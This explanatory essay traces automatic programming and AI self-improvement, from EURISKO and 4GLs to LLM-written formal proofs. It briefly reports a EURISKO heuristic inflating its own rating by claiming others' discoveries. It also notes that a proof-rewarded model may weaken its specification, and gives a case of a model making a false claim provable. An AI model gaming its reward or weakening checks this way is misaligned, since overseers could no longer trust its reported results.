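A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it never gets better at finding optimisations by compiling itself. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, wanted a program that would get better at finding things.

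Before EURISKO, Lenat built AM, a program finished in 1976 that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to use the same number for both inputs of a function, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM arrived at counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, but then made few further discoveries. Lenat concluded that heuristics suited to sets were of little use in number theory, and AM had no way to make new ones.

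EURISKO, Lenat's next program, could apply its heuristics to other heuristics. For example, it started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and derived one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It could also change the heuristics it used to change other heuristics. According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics that could modify themselves, usually without breaking.

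In 1981 Lenat entered a tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion credits on warships, with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed. EURISKO had simulated battles night after night and used the results to change both its ships and its design rules. The fleet consisted mainly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Experienced players found it very odd, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and EURISKO won again, partly by destroying its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow down the rest. EURISKO also worked on circuit design, where it invented a small three-dimensional device that computed two logical functions at once.

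Lenat did much of the work himself. He went through the results in the mornings and discarded heuristics that seemed worthless. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the *Traveller* victory and EURISKO the rest, and said that neither could have won alone.

Lenat also had to step in when the program's scoring went wrong. EURISKO rated each heuristic for its usefulness, and one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic produced something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. A different heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had written, but luckily it deleted itself early on. Lenat eventually stopped EURISKO from modifying a small part of its own code.

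After a time, new heuristics led to too few further improvements, and Lenat could not get the program going again.

All of this is hard to check. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Lenat had never released the code and that apparently nobody had confirmed the results. It raises the possibility that EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious signals. One commenter had looked through Lenat's most detailed papers and still could not tell how the main loop worked. Copies of the code have since turned up in an archive of old Stanford files.

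### Why did it run down?

Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in 1984. They wrote that AM had in essence been an automatic programming system. Each mathematical concept was a short piece of Lisp code, and AM made new concepts by making small changes to that code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to one useful concept often produced another useful one. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them almost always produced something useless. For EURISKO, Lenat therefore designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that a change to one part would more often make sense.

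Lenat later put more emphasis on missing knowledge. A program that knows almost nothing about the world has trouble telling a promising analogy from a silly one. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts by hand, and worked on it for the rest of his life.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, also writing in 1984, questioned how much AM had discovered. They argued that the general method Lenat described did not fully account for AM's best-known results, some of which seemed to depend on special-purpose steps. If so, some of what AM appeared to discover was knowledge Lenat had put in, and AM slowed down when that knowledge ran out. They were writing about AM, but the same doubt applies to EURISKO because Lenat worked so closely with it.

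Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stopped improving itself because it lacked "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities. EURISKO's changes either were blind, like biological mutations, or followed simple rules, so it searched very slowly.

All of these explanations concern the proportion of changes that turn out to be useful. Suppose every useful heuristic leads to 20 new candidates, of which 1 in 100 is useful. Then *k* is 0.2 and discoveries soon die out. If a better language, more knowledge or more insight raised the proportion to 1 in 15, *k* would be 1.33, and discoveries would multiply until the good ideas within reach ran out. Lenat's pruning probably raised the proportion too, in which case the program's own *k* was lower than its results suggest. No one seems to have measured these numbers for EURISKO.

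Unlike EURISKO, today's language models have absorbed a large amount of human knowledge and usually make sensible changes to programs. EURISKO's failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that a self-improvement loop involving them would also stop improving.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange

The 2008 debate was about whether a self-improving AI system could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky thought it might. Hanson asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world, since he had planned a laboratory that would keep building tools for building better tools.

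Yudkowsky answered that a computer might give people a 10 percent advantage on various problems, some of which involve designing computers. The computer still did not help with a lot of the work, so *k* was below 1. Other people could also copy many of the ideas, so Engelbart could not keep the benefits to himself.

Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that most gains in office work were irrelevant because they do not help make better tools. He mentioned that some programmers still preferred Emacs, a 1970s text editor that can be used without a mouse, and doubted that computer science would be so far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

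Hanson also objected more broadly that many past innovations had opened up new things to improve, and so made further growth possible, yet the rate of economic growth has very rarely changed. He asked why only changes to a mind should count as "recursive". Yudkowsky thought the most important difference was that people had improved their tools and knowledge with brains whose basic design stayed the same, whereas an AI system might redesign the processes it uses to redesign itself. He argued that a trend from before such a loop existed could not show what the loop would do.

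Neither of them claimed that compilers, EURISKO or Engelbart's tools had set off runaway growth. They disagreed about whether a much smarter system would belong in the same category as these tools. The historical cases can't settle this because none involved a system that became much better at improving itself. Hanson's argument is a good reason to want strong evidence before expecting a break with the past, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

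Yudkowsky's further claim looks weaker. He thought that a system feeding its improvements back into itself should either stall or improve explosively, because anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter, Phil Goetz, objected that this held only if nothing else in the process slowed it down, and that repeated research in a single field brings diminishing returns. The elasticity models partly support Goetz, because progress in their "fizzling" regime slows but never stops.

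Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* that EURISKO's ad hoc kind of self-modification would end in catastrophe if people pursued it far enough, although EURISKO itself had not gone nearly that far.

### Speed and skill

Extra speed and extra skill affect a self-improvement loop differently. Suppose a program is skilled enough to find 100 improvements to itself, at a rate of one a day. If the improvements only make it faster, it finds all 100 in less than 100 days and then stops. If they make it more skilled, each round lets it find improvements it would otherwise have missed, and it never runs out as long as *k* stays at 1 or above.

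Greater speed can sometimes lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler found new improvements when it ran faster, and a research group with more good ideas than time to test them would benefit in the same way. A system can also gain skill and still stop improving itself, as EURISKO did after acquiring some useful new heuristics.

To show what would have made Engelbart's tools different, Yudkowsky imagined a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. The example leaves out the hardest part, which is using the added intelligence to build a better mouse. Engelbart would have gained the same one point per click whether or not he designed anything. For a loop, he would have needed to build a mouse that gave two points per click, and then use that mouse to build a better one still. Whether he could have kept going would have depended on how much harder each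 mouse was to build than the last.

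## Why did fourth-generation languages and CASE tools not speed up whole projects?

The makers of fourth-generation languages (4GLs) and CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools promised companies faster software projects, not products that would rewrite themselves as EURISKO did. 4GLs let users simply ask for a report, and CASE tools turned design diagrams into code. Both made some jobs several times faster, but whole projects usually sped up much less, mainly because writing code was a fairly small part of the work.

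### A report in four lines

Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, the manual for a widely used 4GL, contains a four-line request for a report on salaries by department. It also lists ten steps that a programmer would have to spell out in a language such as Cobol to get the same report. The table matches the request to these steps.

| FOCUS request | What a Cobol programmer had to spell out |
|---|---|
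| `TABLE FILE filename` | Open the file, and close it at the end |
| `SUM SALARY COLUMN-TOTAL` | Read a record, find the salary, add it to the total, go back for the next record until none are left, then print the grand total |
| `BY DEPARTMENT` | Sort the records by department beforehand, and print a line for each department with everything in the right position |
| `END` | Stop |

FOCUS already contains a general procedure for producing reports, so the request only has to specify which file to use, which numbers to add up and how to group them. This works because most business reports are very similar.

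*Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages* (Gray, 1986), a US National Bureau of Standards handbook, gives a similar example. Three lines of an invented 4GL print the names and addresses of all customers in a range of postcodes. The same job takes 19 lines of Basic, and only about four of them concern customers. The others open and close the file, repeat the loop and print any error message.

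### From diagrams to code

*Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (Banker and Kauffman, 1991) describes three types of CASE tools. "Upper" tools helped with analysis and design, "lower" tools with writing and testing code, and integrated tools with both.

A designer might draw one box for customers, another for orders, and a line between them to show that a customer can place many orders. An integrated tool stored this diagram in a repository, a central database of designs and finished parts, and could generate the matching database tables from it. If the designer also drew a data-entry screen, the tool generated the code to display it. But this kind of diagram did not specify what the computer should do when a customer with unpaid bills placed a large order, so somebody had to decide that and write it down.

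At the investment bank First Boston, developers wrote such decisions in a simple "rules language". The bank had tested the CASE tools on the market, found none good enough, and built its own, called High Productivity Systems (HPS). HPS generators translated the rules into Cobol, C and other languages, so developers could write a rule once and run it on personal computers, minicomputers or mainframes.

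### Trials and field data

Early accounts of 4GLs were enthusiastic. The market research firm INPUT (1983) expected their use to grow rapidly and credited them with reducing the backlog of programs that companies were waiting for. *Productivity in the Forth Generation* (Green, 1984) described six companies that had raised their productivity severalfold with 4GLs and related methods. Green chose these companies because they had succeeded, so their results show that such gains were possible but not how common they were. INPUT was less enthusiastic by 1985, when it subtitled its *Fourth Generation Languages Update* "Potential Unrealized" and remarked that the claims would be all too familiar to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

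By then, academic researchers had also taken up the question, including Harel and McLean (1985) in *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity*. Three years later, Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in Cobol, in the 4GL dBase III, and in PC/Focus, the personal-computer version of the 4GL FOCUS. Both 4GL versions had less code than the Cobol version, but only the dBase III version took less time to develop, while the PC/Focus version took more. The Cobol program clearly performed best.

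The result came from one application, so it can't settle much, and it was disputed. Sheidler (1988), in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, wrote on behalf of the maker of PC/Focus that 31 lines were enough for the application. Misra and Jalics replied that they had tried this solution and it did not work. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the experimental setup and the conclusion that 4GLs were unnecessary, but Misra and Jalics denied having drawn that conclusion.

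Field data cover far more projects, although nobody controlled the conditions. Most field studies measure output in function points. These count what a program offers its users, such as inputs, reports, files and enquiries, with an adjustment for complexity. The count does not depend on the programming language, and two people who count the same program usually agree to within about 10 percent.

*Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989) analysed 344 projects that the mostly British clients of the consultancy Butler Cox carried out between 1985 and 1988. 4GLs made up only 10 percent of the code but provided as much as 30 percent of the functions, while Cobol made up 62 percent of the code and provided 46 percent of the functions. A line of 4GL code therefore provided about four times as much functionality as a line of Cobol. Small and medium-sized projects that relied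 heavily on 4GLs delivered function points about three times as fast as similar projects that used them little.

A threefold gain is large, though well short of the tenfold gain that James Martin had demanded of a 4GL. Some of it may be due to companies choosing 4GLs for easier jobs, since Woodward could not always separate cause from effect. Using a 4GL did not guarantee a gain either. The best results on Woodward's productivity index, which rates how efficiently teams produce code, came from RPG, a third-generation language, and the worst came from a 4GL called Ideal.

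The gains from 4GLs were smaller across the whole organisation. Few projects used only a 4GL, and most also used Cobol. On one range of IBM mainframes, programmers wrote so much of the code in assembly language that it cancelled out the gains from 4GLs. The clients made good use of 4GLs for new systems, but Woodward found that having to maintain all their old ones offset the gains. The use of 4GLs did not grow significantly over the period.

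### How much of a project was coding?

Woodward's index measured effort and time only in the "main build", which came after the feasibility study and functional design and before years of maintenance. A tool could therefore score very well on the index and still save a company little overall.

*Application Software Prototyping and Fourth Generation Languages* (Fisher, 1987), a Bureau of Standards handbook, put detailed design and coding at only 20 to 30 percent of the effort over a program's whole life. Fisher used this to explain why structured programming, a 1970s method of organising code more clearly, had disappointing results. The method had raised productivity by 15 to 25 percent, but if that gain applied only to detailed design and coding, it reduced total effort by just 3 to 6 percent.

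The same division of effort shows what a 4GL could have achieved. By Amdahl's law, if coding and detailed design take 30 percent of the effort and become ten times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1.37

times faster. The table gives the other cases.

| Detailed design and coding become | Whole job, if they took 20% | Whole job, if they took 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 1.15 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
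| 10 times faster | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Instant | 1.25 | 1.43 |

Whether 4GLs made coding three or ten times faster hardly matters here. Someone who watched a programmer produce a report in an hour instead of a day could accurately describe an enormous gain, even though the company's total costs fell by only a fifth or a quarter.

Fortran could reduce costs much more, because coding and debugging had usually made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem. By Backus's figures, they would have made up only 20 to 43 percent of the smaller total afterwards. The comparison with Fisher's figures is rough, because Fisher included maintenance and Backus did not. But it suggests that the first wave of automatic programming had already achieved much of the possible saving from faster coding, which left less for the next wave.

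The calculation also treats the other stages as fixed, so it may understate what 4GLs could save. Fisher recommended them for building prototypes that users could try out and criticise before the real work began. With a 4GL, a team could build one in days or weeks instead of weeks or months. Users often discover what they need only when they see a working program, so an early prototype could prevent expensive changes later. To get these savings, a company would have had to change how it ran its projects as well as its programming language.

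### Slow programs and narrow uses

Unlike Fortran users, 4GL users often had to accept slower programs, because a general procedure for producing any report does work that a program written for one report can leave out. Gray listed hardware use and slow response times among the main concerns about 4GLs. Middleton (1993), in *Computer Language*, interviewed 16 software developers who had switched to a 4GL or considered it, and concluded that switching could bring considerable hardware costs, inflexibility and planning errors, which the benefits were unlikely to outweigh.

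How much the slower code mattered depended on how often a program ran. Suppose the 4GL version of a program takes half a second longer to run than the Cobol version. Nobody would notice the delay in a monthly report, but for a bank transaction that customers make 10,000 times a day, it would add up to 83 minutes of computer time every day, which gives the bank a good reason to stay with Cobol.

Machine time was probably not the most important limit, though, because better hardware would soon have removed it. Fisher cites an estimate that hardware had improved a millionfold in 30 years, while programmers' output in lines of code had risen 15-fold.

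A more lasting problem was that each tool suited only certain jobs. Schussel (1988), in *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages*, divided 4GLs into five categories. Query and reporting packages were very good at retrieving information from an existing database but unsuitable for updating files. Other 4GLs could replace Cobol more fully but were meant for people who already knew how to program. Products that were easy to use tended to have a narrower range of uses.

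First Boston's tool, HPS, had a similar bias. In its first year, teams building online systems, in which traders work at a screen, produced 32.1 function points per person-month. Teams building batch systems, which process large numbers of transactions unattended, produced 9.4. One reason was that HPS had a screen-painting facility early on, but batch systems had little use for it. Batch systems relied more on library routines in older languages, which HPS handled poorly at first.

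### CASE tools on the shelf

Many companies bought CASE tools and then hardly used them. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, cites a study which found that a year after the tools were introduced, nobody was using 70 percent of them, only one group was using another 25 percent, and 5 percent were widely used, though not to capacity. Kemerer does not describe how the study was done, but the other surveys he mentions are consistent with its findings. In one of them, only 24 percent of 63 leading organisations used CASE at all.

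Kemerer thought managers' impatience was part of the reason. People new to a complicated tool are usually slower at first, and managers who expected an immediate gain gave up. Estimates of the length of this slow period ranged from about six months to more than two years. One trade publication advised companies to expect half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and an improvement of 30 to 50 percent after that.

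On those figures, a team loses three months' worth of work in the first half-year. From the end of the first year, it needs six to ten months of improved productivity to make up the loss. The tool would therefore break even after 18 to 22 months, and a manager who reviewed it after one year would see only the lost work.

But some companies had looked carefully and were still unimpressed. The software company Dun & Bradstreet spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE products, and according to Butler Cox (1991) found none robust enough for building its future packages. One of its main complaints was that the tools shortened development time too little. In Woodward's data, projects that used analysts' workbenches, the tools for drawing up designs, had lower productivity than others of the same size. Woodward suspected poor training and misuse. The tools associated with higher productivity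 were those that generated code for processing transactions, a standard and repetitive task.

Low adoption matters for any feedback loop, because an unused tool has no effect on the next round. If a quarter of the staff use a tool that doubles their output, total output rises by only 25 percent.

### Brooks and the difficulty that remains

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known explanation of why programming tools bring limited gains. He distinguished the essential difficulty of working out what a program must do and how its many parts fit together from the accidental difficulty of expressing this in a programming language and making it run on a real machine.

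In a payroll program, remembering to close the file is an accidental difficulty, which a 4GL removes. Deciding how much overtime to pay someone who changed departments mid-month is an essential difficulty, and it is just as hard in FOCUS as in Cobol.

Brooks predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. His reasoning again follows Amdahl's law, since removing accidental difficulty can make programming ten times more productive only if that difficulty takes up at least nine tenths of the effort. Brooks thought its share was much smaller, because high-level languages had already removed much of it.

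He did not measure that share, and the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. His argument also applies only to tools that help people express decisions they have already made. A tool that could read the company's pay agreement and work out a sensible overtime rule would reduce the essential difficulty as well. No 4GL or CASE tool could do that, but language models can at least be used to try.

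### The bank that gained more

First Boston seems to have come close to the tenfold gain that Brooks thought unlikely. Banker and Kauffman studied 20 projects there and found that average productivity rose from 15.6 function points per person-month in the first year of HPS to 121.6 in the second. They estimated that the bank's productivity before HPS was only about 8 to 10.

Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of projects. Online systems, the type HPS handled best, made up five of the 13 projects in the first year and six of the seven in the second. Productivity still grew about fourfold within each type, from 32.1 to 135.4 for online projects and from 9.4 to 38.4 for batch projects, though the second-year batch figure comes from a single project. The earlier level of 8 to 10 is also uncertain, because it comes from consultants' estimates and managers' impressions. Banker and Kauffman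 also excluded one very unproductive project as an outlier. Its specifications had kept changing, a problem that faster coding does not fix.

The bank's project managers estimated a smaller gain. They thought the same kind of system would take 115 percent longer with traditional methods, which would make work with HPS slightly more than twice as fast.

A small pilot project may help explain the difference. *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)* (Banker and Kauffman, 1992) describes how one developer built a sales-tracking system of 373 function points in six weeks, a rate of 248 per person-month. The developer had started from a finished functional design, so Banker and Kauffman reduced the rate by about 40 percent, to 149, to allow for planning, analysis and design.

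A deduction of 40 percent is too small if that figure is the early stages' share of the work in conventional projects and the tool did not speed those stages up. At 10 function points per person-month, a conventional team would need about 37 person-months for such a system, including 15 for the early stages. Adding the developer's month and a half to those 15 gives a rate of about 23 function points per person-month, which is 2.3 times the conventional rate and close to the managers' estimate. The true figure was probably higher, because such a small pilot is unlikely to have needed 15 person-months of planning, but the result depends heavily on the early stages, which nobody timed.

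Even on a cautious reading, First Boston gained substantially, and most of the gain seems to have come from reuse. HPS kept every screen, rule and report in its repository, where other teams could find them. Developers built 55 percent of the parts of a typical application from scratch in the first year, and only 25 percent in the second. Banker and Kauffman estimated that halving the share of new parts went with almost four times as many function points for the same labour. This is consistent with Brooks, who also recommended using existing software where possible. A team that reuses a finished part avoids designing it as well as coding it.

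The repository also worked rather like the growing library that Hopper had described in 1952, since each finished application left parts that made later ones cheaper. This feedback loop was limited, because people still had to write every new part and the savings were largest for applications that resembled earlier ones. The parts were also made for jobs such as settling trades and tracking securities, so they would have been of little use for building a better version of HPS (the bank had committed $65 million to HPS and its new applications combined). The gains in trading software therefore did little to speed up the improvement of the tool itself.

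## Why could programs not be generated from specifications, and can they be now?

4GLs and CASE tools still left people to work out most of a program's logic. From the 1970s to the 1990s, some AI researchers hoped to automate this. A person would write a specification, a statement of what a program must do that is exact enough to build from or check against, and the computer would work out how to do it. These systems could handle only small programs and a few narrow fields. With anything larger, the computer had too many possible steps to search through, and the specification left out too much. Language models have largely removed the search problem and much of the problem of incomplete specifications.

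### From specification to code

*Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) described DEDALUS, a system that used logical rules to derive a program from its specification, an approach called deductive synthesis. The specification stated the program's purpose without hinting at a method, and DEDALUS rewrote it repeatedly until it became a program. Many of the rules expressed facts about subjects such as numbers, lists or sets.

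Rich and Waters give the specification and the finished code of a small program that reads octal numbers. These use only the digits 0 to 7, and each place is worth eight times the place to its right, so octal 132 means 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2 = 90. Four steps lead from this definition to the central part of the code:

- By definition, the value of the digits d₁ d₂ … dₙ is d₁ × 8ⁿ⁻¹ + … + dₙ₋₁ × 8 + dₙ.
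- Every term except the last contains a factor of 8. Taking it out gives 8 × (the value of all the digits but the last) + dₙ.
- The same rule applies to the shorter number, and so on until no digits remain. The value of no digits is 0.
- A program can therefore work in the opposite direction. It starts with V = 0 and, for each digit from left to right, replaces V with 8 × V + the digit.

For octal 132, V goes from 0 to 1, then to 11, then to 90. No step in the derivation changes the value being computed, so the final loop must be correct if the definition is. The derivation is a proof that every octal number has a value, and it contains the program because it shows how to find that value.

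The hard part is choosing the steps. A person soon sees that it helps to split off the last digit, but a computer might instead split off the first digit or reorder the terms. If ten rules apply at every step, there are 10,000 possible four-step derivations and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step ones. In 1992 Rich and Waters reported that no deductive system could yet prove the theorems needed for programs of realistic size. Most such systems relied on advice from the user, but people who want to avoid programming probably don't want to help prove theorems either.

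A proof also doesn't favour the better of two correct programs. A program that followed the definition literally and computed every power of 8 from scratch would be as correct as the loop, but slower.

Other researchers tried to reduce the searching by starting from something closer to a program. In SETL, a language based on mathematical sets, a programmer could write "for all x in S" and leave the compiler to decide how to store S in memory. The compiler was only moderately good at this, so programmers could add instructions about storage, but they often found it hard to choose the right ones. GIST, a more ambitious language, let people refer to past events and state rules that the program must never break, but by 1992 nobody had finished a compiler for it.

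### What specifications leave out

Even a perfect compiler for specifications would have solved only part of the problem. *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) argued that automatic programming also needs a way to acquire the specification.

Rich and Waters describe their octal program in two English sentences. The program returns the value of the octal number in a text, or −1 if the text contains no octal number. The description doesn't say what to do with a number too big for the computer to store. If the largest integer it can store is 32,767, for example, then octal 100000, which is 32,768, is too big. Rich and Waters imagine a system that points this out, and a user who decides that the program should return −1 in this case too. Later the user asks for the program to accept minus signs, and the system has to warn that −1 could now be either an error or a correct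 answer.

They wanted this kind of conversation from the Programmer's Apprentice, their project at MIT. It was meant to help programmers rather than replace them. It drew on a large stock of ready-made terms and standard pieces of programs so that it did not have to derive everything from first principles.

Specifications for larger programs have far more gaps. To specify cash withdrawals, a bank might write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an account and an amount. Rich and Waters list some of what is missing, such as the layout of every screen, protection against fraud by the bank's own staff, and what should happen if the line to the central computer fails. They conclude that no requirement can be complete. Legal contracts are also incomplete, and work only because both sides try to act in good faith. Similarly, an automatic programming system would have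 to make sensible assumptions about everything the user had not mentioned. Deductive synthesis was badly suited to this because it accepts any program that satisfies the specification as written.

The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant, a US Air Force research programme that began in the 1980s, was also meant to preserve the reasons behind a program by recording each requirement and design decision. Maintainers would then be able to change the specification and generate the program again. David Barstow, a researcher at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, wrote in the National Academies' *Position Statements* (about 1989) that over two thirds of a large system's cost came after delivery. Much of this was because maintainers had to work out why the original developers had made their choices. But the programme produced demonstration systems rather than tools in general use.

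### Why every project gave something up

According to Rich and Waters, ease of use, breadth and full automation trade off against each other because short requests depend on shared knowledge. Suppose a manager asks for a new accounting system. An accountant turns the vague request into detailed accounting rules, a systems analyst turns those into a technical specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows only accounting never has to talk to someone who knows only programming. A system that did all of this alone, for any customer, would need expertise in every customer's field.

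| Approach | Ordinary users can instruct it | Works in any field | Needs no human help | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level languages | No | Yes | Yes | SETL |
| Narrow generators | Yes | No | Yes | Screen painters |
| Assistants | Yes | Yes | No | Programmer's Apprentice |

Narrow generators were the most successful at producing finished programs without a programmer. They included screen painters and high-level languages for business data processing, which fairly ordinary compilers could translate.

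Generators for more difficult fields remained mostly experimental. Barstow built an experimental system to write software that interprets measurements from oil wells, and concluded in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* that knowledge of the field mattered at least as much as logical deduction. The thesis *Software Construction Using Components* introduced Draco, a system meant to combine several fields, each with its own small language. The largest example in the thesis used eight of these languages and produced about 20 pages of code.

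Someone had to design a language for each new field, and building one generator did little to help build the next. In his later statement, Barstow still said Schlumberger's biggest software problem was that its programmers often wrote essentially the same software several times.

### Parnas's objection

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineering researcher David Parnas doubted that automatic programming would ever be very different from ordinary programming. He had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its planned missile defence system. He wrote that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had. The oldest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, proposed that a programmer type a short code and let the computer punch the matching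 holes in a paper tape.

He thought specifications would follow this pattern too. Writing a specification that describes an algorithm is programming. If the specification does not describe one, the computer has to find it, and the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient". People also make mistakes in specifications, just as they do in programs.

The first part of this argument is partly about terminology. Fortran was only a higher-level language, but it cut the cost of each working instruction to about a quarter. We can therefore infer little about how much a new tool will save from Parnas's description of automatic programming as programming in a higher-level language.

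His point about efficiency described the systems of 1985 well, but it no longer holds in general. Someone who asks a language model in plain English for a program to read octal numbers can expect to get the fast loop without mentioning an algorithm. The model does not need to search through 10,000 derivations, because it has learned from many programs that do similar things.

His point about mistakes has held up better. He argued that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for missile defence, because nobody could know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would be like. Better programming tools of any kind would not have helped.

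### Gaps that general knowledge can fill

In 1992 Rich and Waters thought that conversing in natural language was far beyond AI, and that nothing suggested AI would soon be an expert in every field. Language models can now converse in natural language and are reasonably close to being experts in every field. An accountant can ask for a program in ordinary accounting terms, and a model competent in both accounting and programming can often write it without further help.

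The request is still incomplete, so the model has to guess. Suppose that a cash machine jams after the bank has taken the money from the customer's account. A model's general knowledge probably includes the fact that banks normally return the money, but it cannot include the fact that this bank's central computer processes refunds only at night. The bank's documents, or someone who works there, could supply that detail. But if the bank has never decided whether customers may make another withdrawal while they wait for a refund, somebody has to make that decision.

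Software also depends on many rules that people know but have not written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies errors that break such rules. For example, a shop's website might accept the same discount voucher twice without crashing. Automated tools rarely detect these errors. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. So besides writing code from a specification, models can help recover the parts that nobody wrote down.

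### Proofs for 123 libraries

A project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem shows unusually clearly the difference between proving that a program meets a specification and deciding what the specification should be. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

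All of these libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried caused no crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected results of 239 of these tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs that the compiled programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Rocq, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

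The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, all performing simple mathematical tasks, so producing proofs has clearly become much easier.

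Nobody had to decide what the libraries should do, though. "It must not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, and the fuzz tests already indicated which parts of the code to run. A version of the octal program that returned 7 for every input would meet this requirement. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what a detailed specification says, and writing that specification took experts years. Comparing the recent project's few weeks with those years exaggerates how much faster verification has become, because it mostly proved a much simpler property.

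The project also included some fuller specifications, which people had already supplied in other forms. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, designed to match the standard interpreter. The two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known special cases.

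Mathematics offers an even clearer example of a program generated from a specification. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate results. The specification was the theorem's statement, which fits on one line and dates from around 1637, when Fermat wrote it down.

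### A valid proof of the wrong statement

If it becomes easy to prove that code meets its specification, people might not need to review the code that AI systems write, which would remove a bottleneck. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

However, the checker cannot determine whether the statement is the right one. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that the proofs need no human review but points out that the definitions and the description of the machine the program is supposed to run on do. The proofs for the 123 libraries, for example, assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux.

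Models can write specifications too, but so far they do it less reliably than they write proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes one case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's own code. Descriptions of this kind by leading models scored almost 100 percent for correct syntax and about 46 percent for matching the real program.

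Another test gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated the claim into formal language but specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version was provable even though the original claim was false.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the view that specifications need experts. The failures are still real, and they are especially worrying if a system is rewarded for completing proofs, because weakening the statement to be proved is often easier than fixing the program. But the percentages describe particular models on particular tests, and models have been improving quickly at similar tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat 46 percent as a lasting limit.

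Incomplete specifications can also be useful. Tolmach and Klaus report that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a model write formal descriptions of one of the company's programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, though this did not establish that the program was correct.

A more lasting difficulty is that some software has no single standard of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose best design depends on taste and on who is sitting in it.

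### Specifications in research

Some AI R&D comes with a nearly complete specification. If engineers want a faster routine for multiplying large tables of numbers, they can check its answers against the old routine's and time both. The old routine serves as the reference, as the standard interpreter did for the Python project. Language models can do a lot of this work with little guidance. The work feeds directly into the loop because faster routines make training and experiments cheaper.

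A test of whether language models learn faster if they train on easy texts first is harder to specify. A team can state exactly what the training code should do, but it also has to decide what counts as an easy text, how large a model to train, and how big an improvement would justify a larger experiment. Parnas observed that developers often cannot make such decisions until they have a system to play with, and that requirements are easy to settle in advance only for people who have built something similar. Researchers usually try things nobody has done before, so they tend to work out the specification as the results come in.

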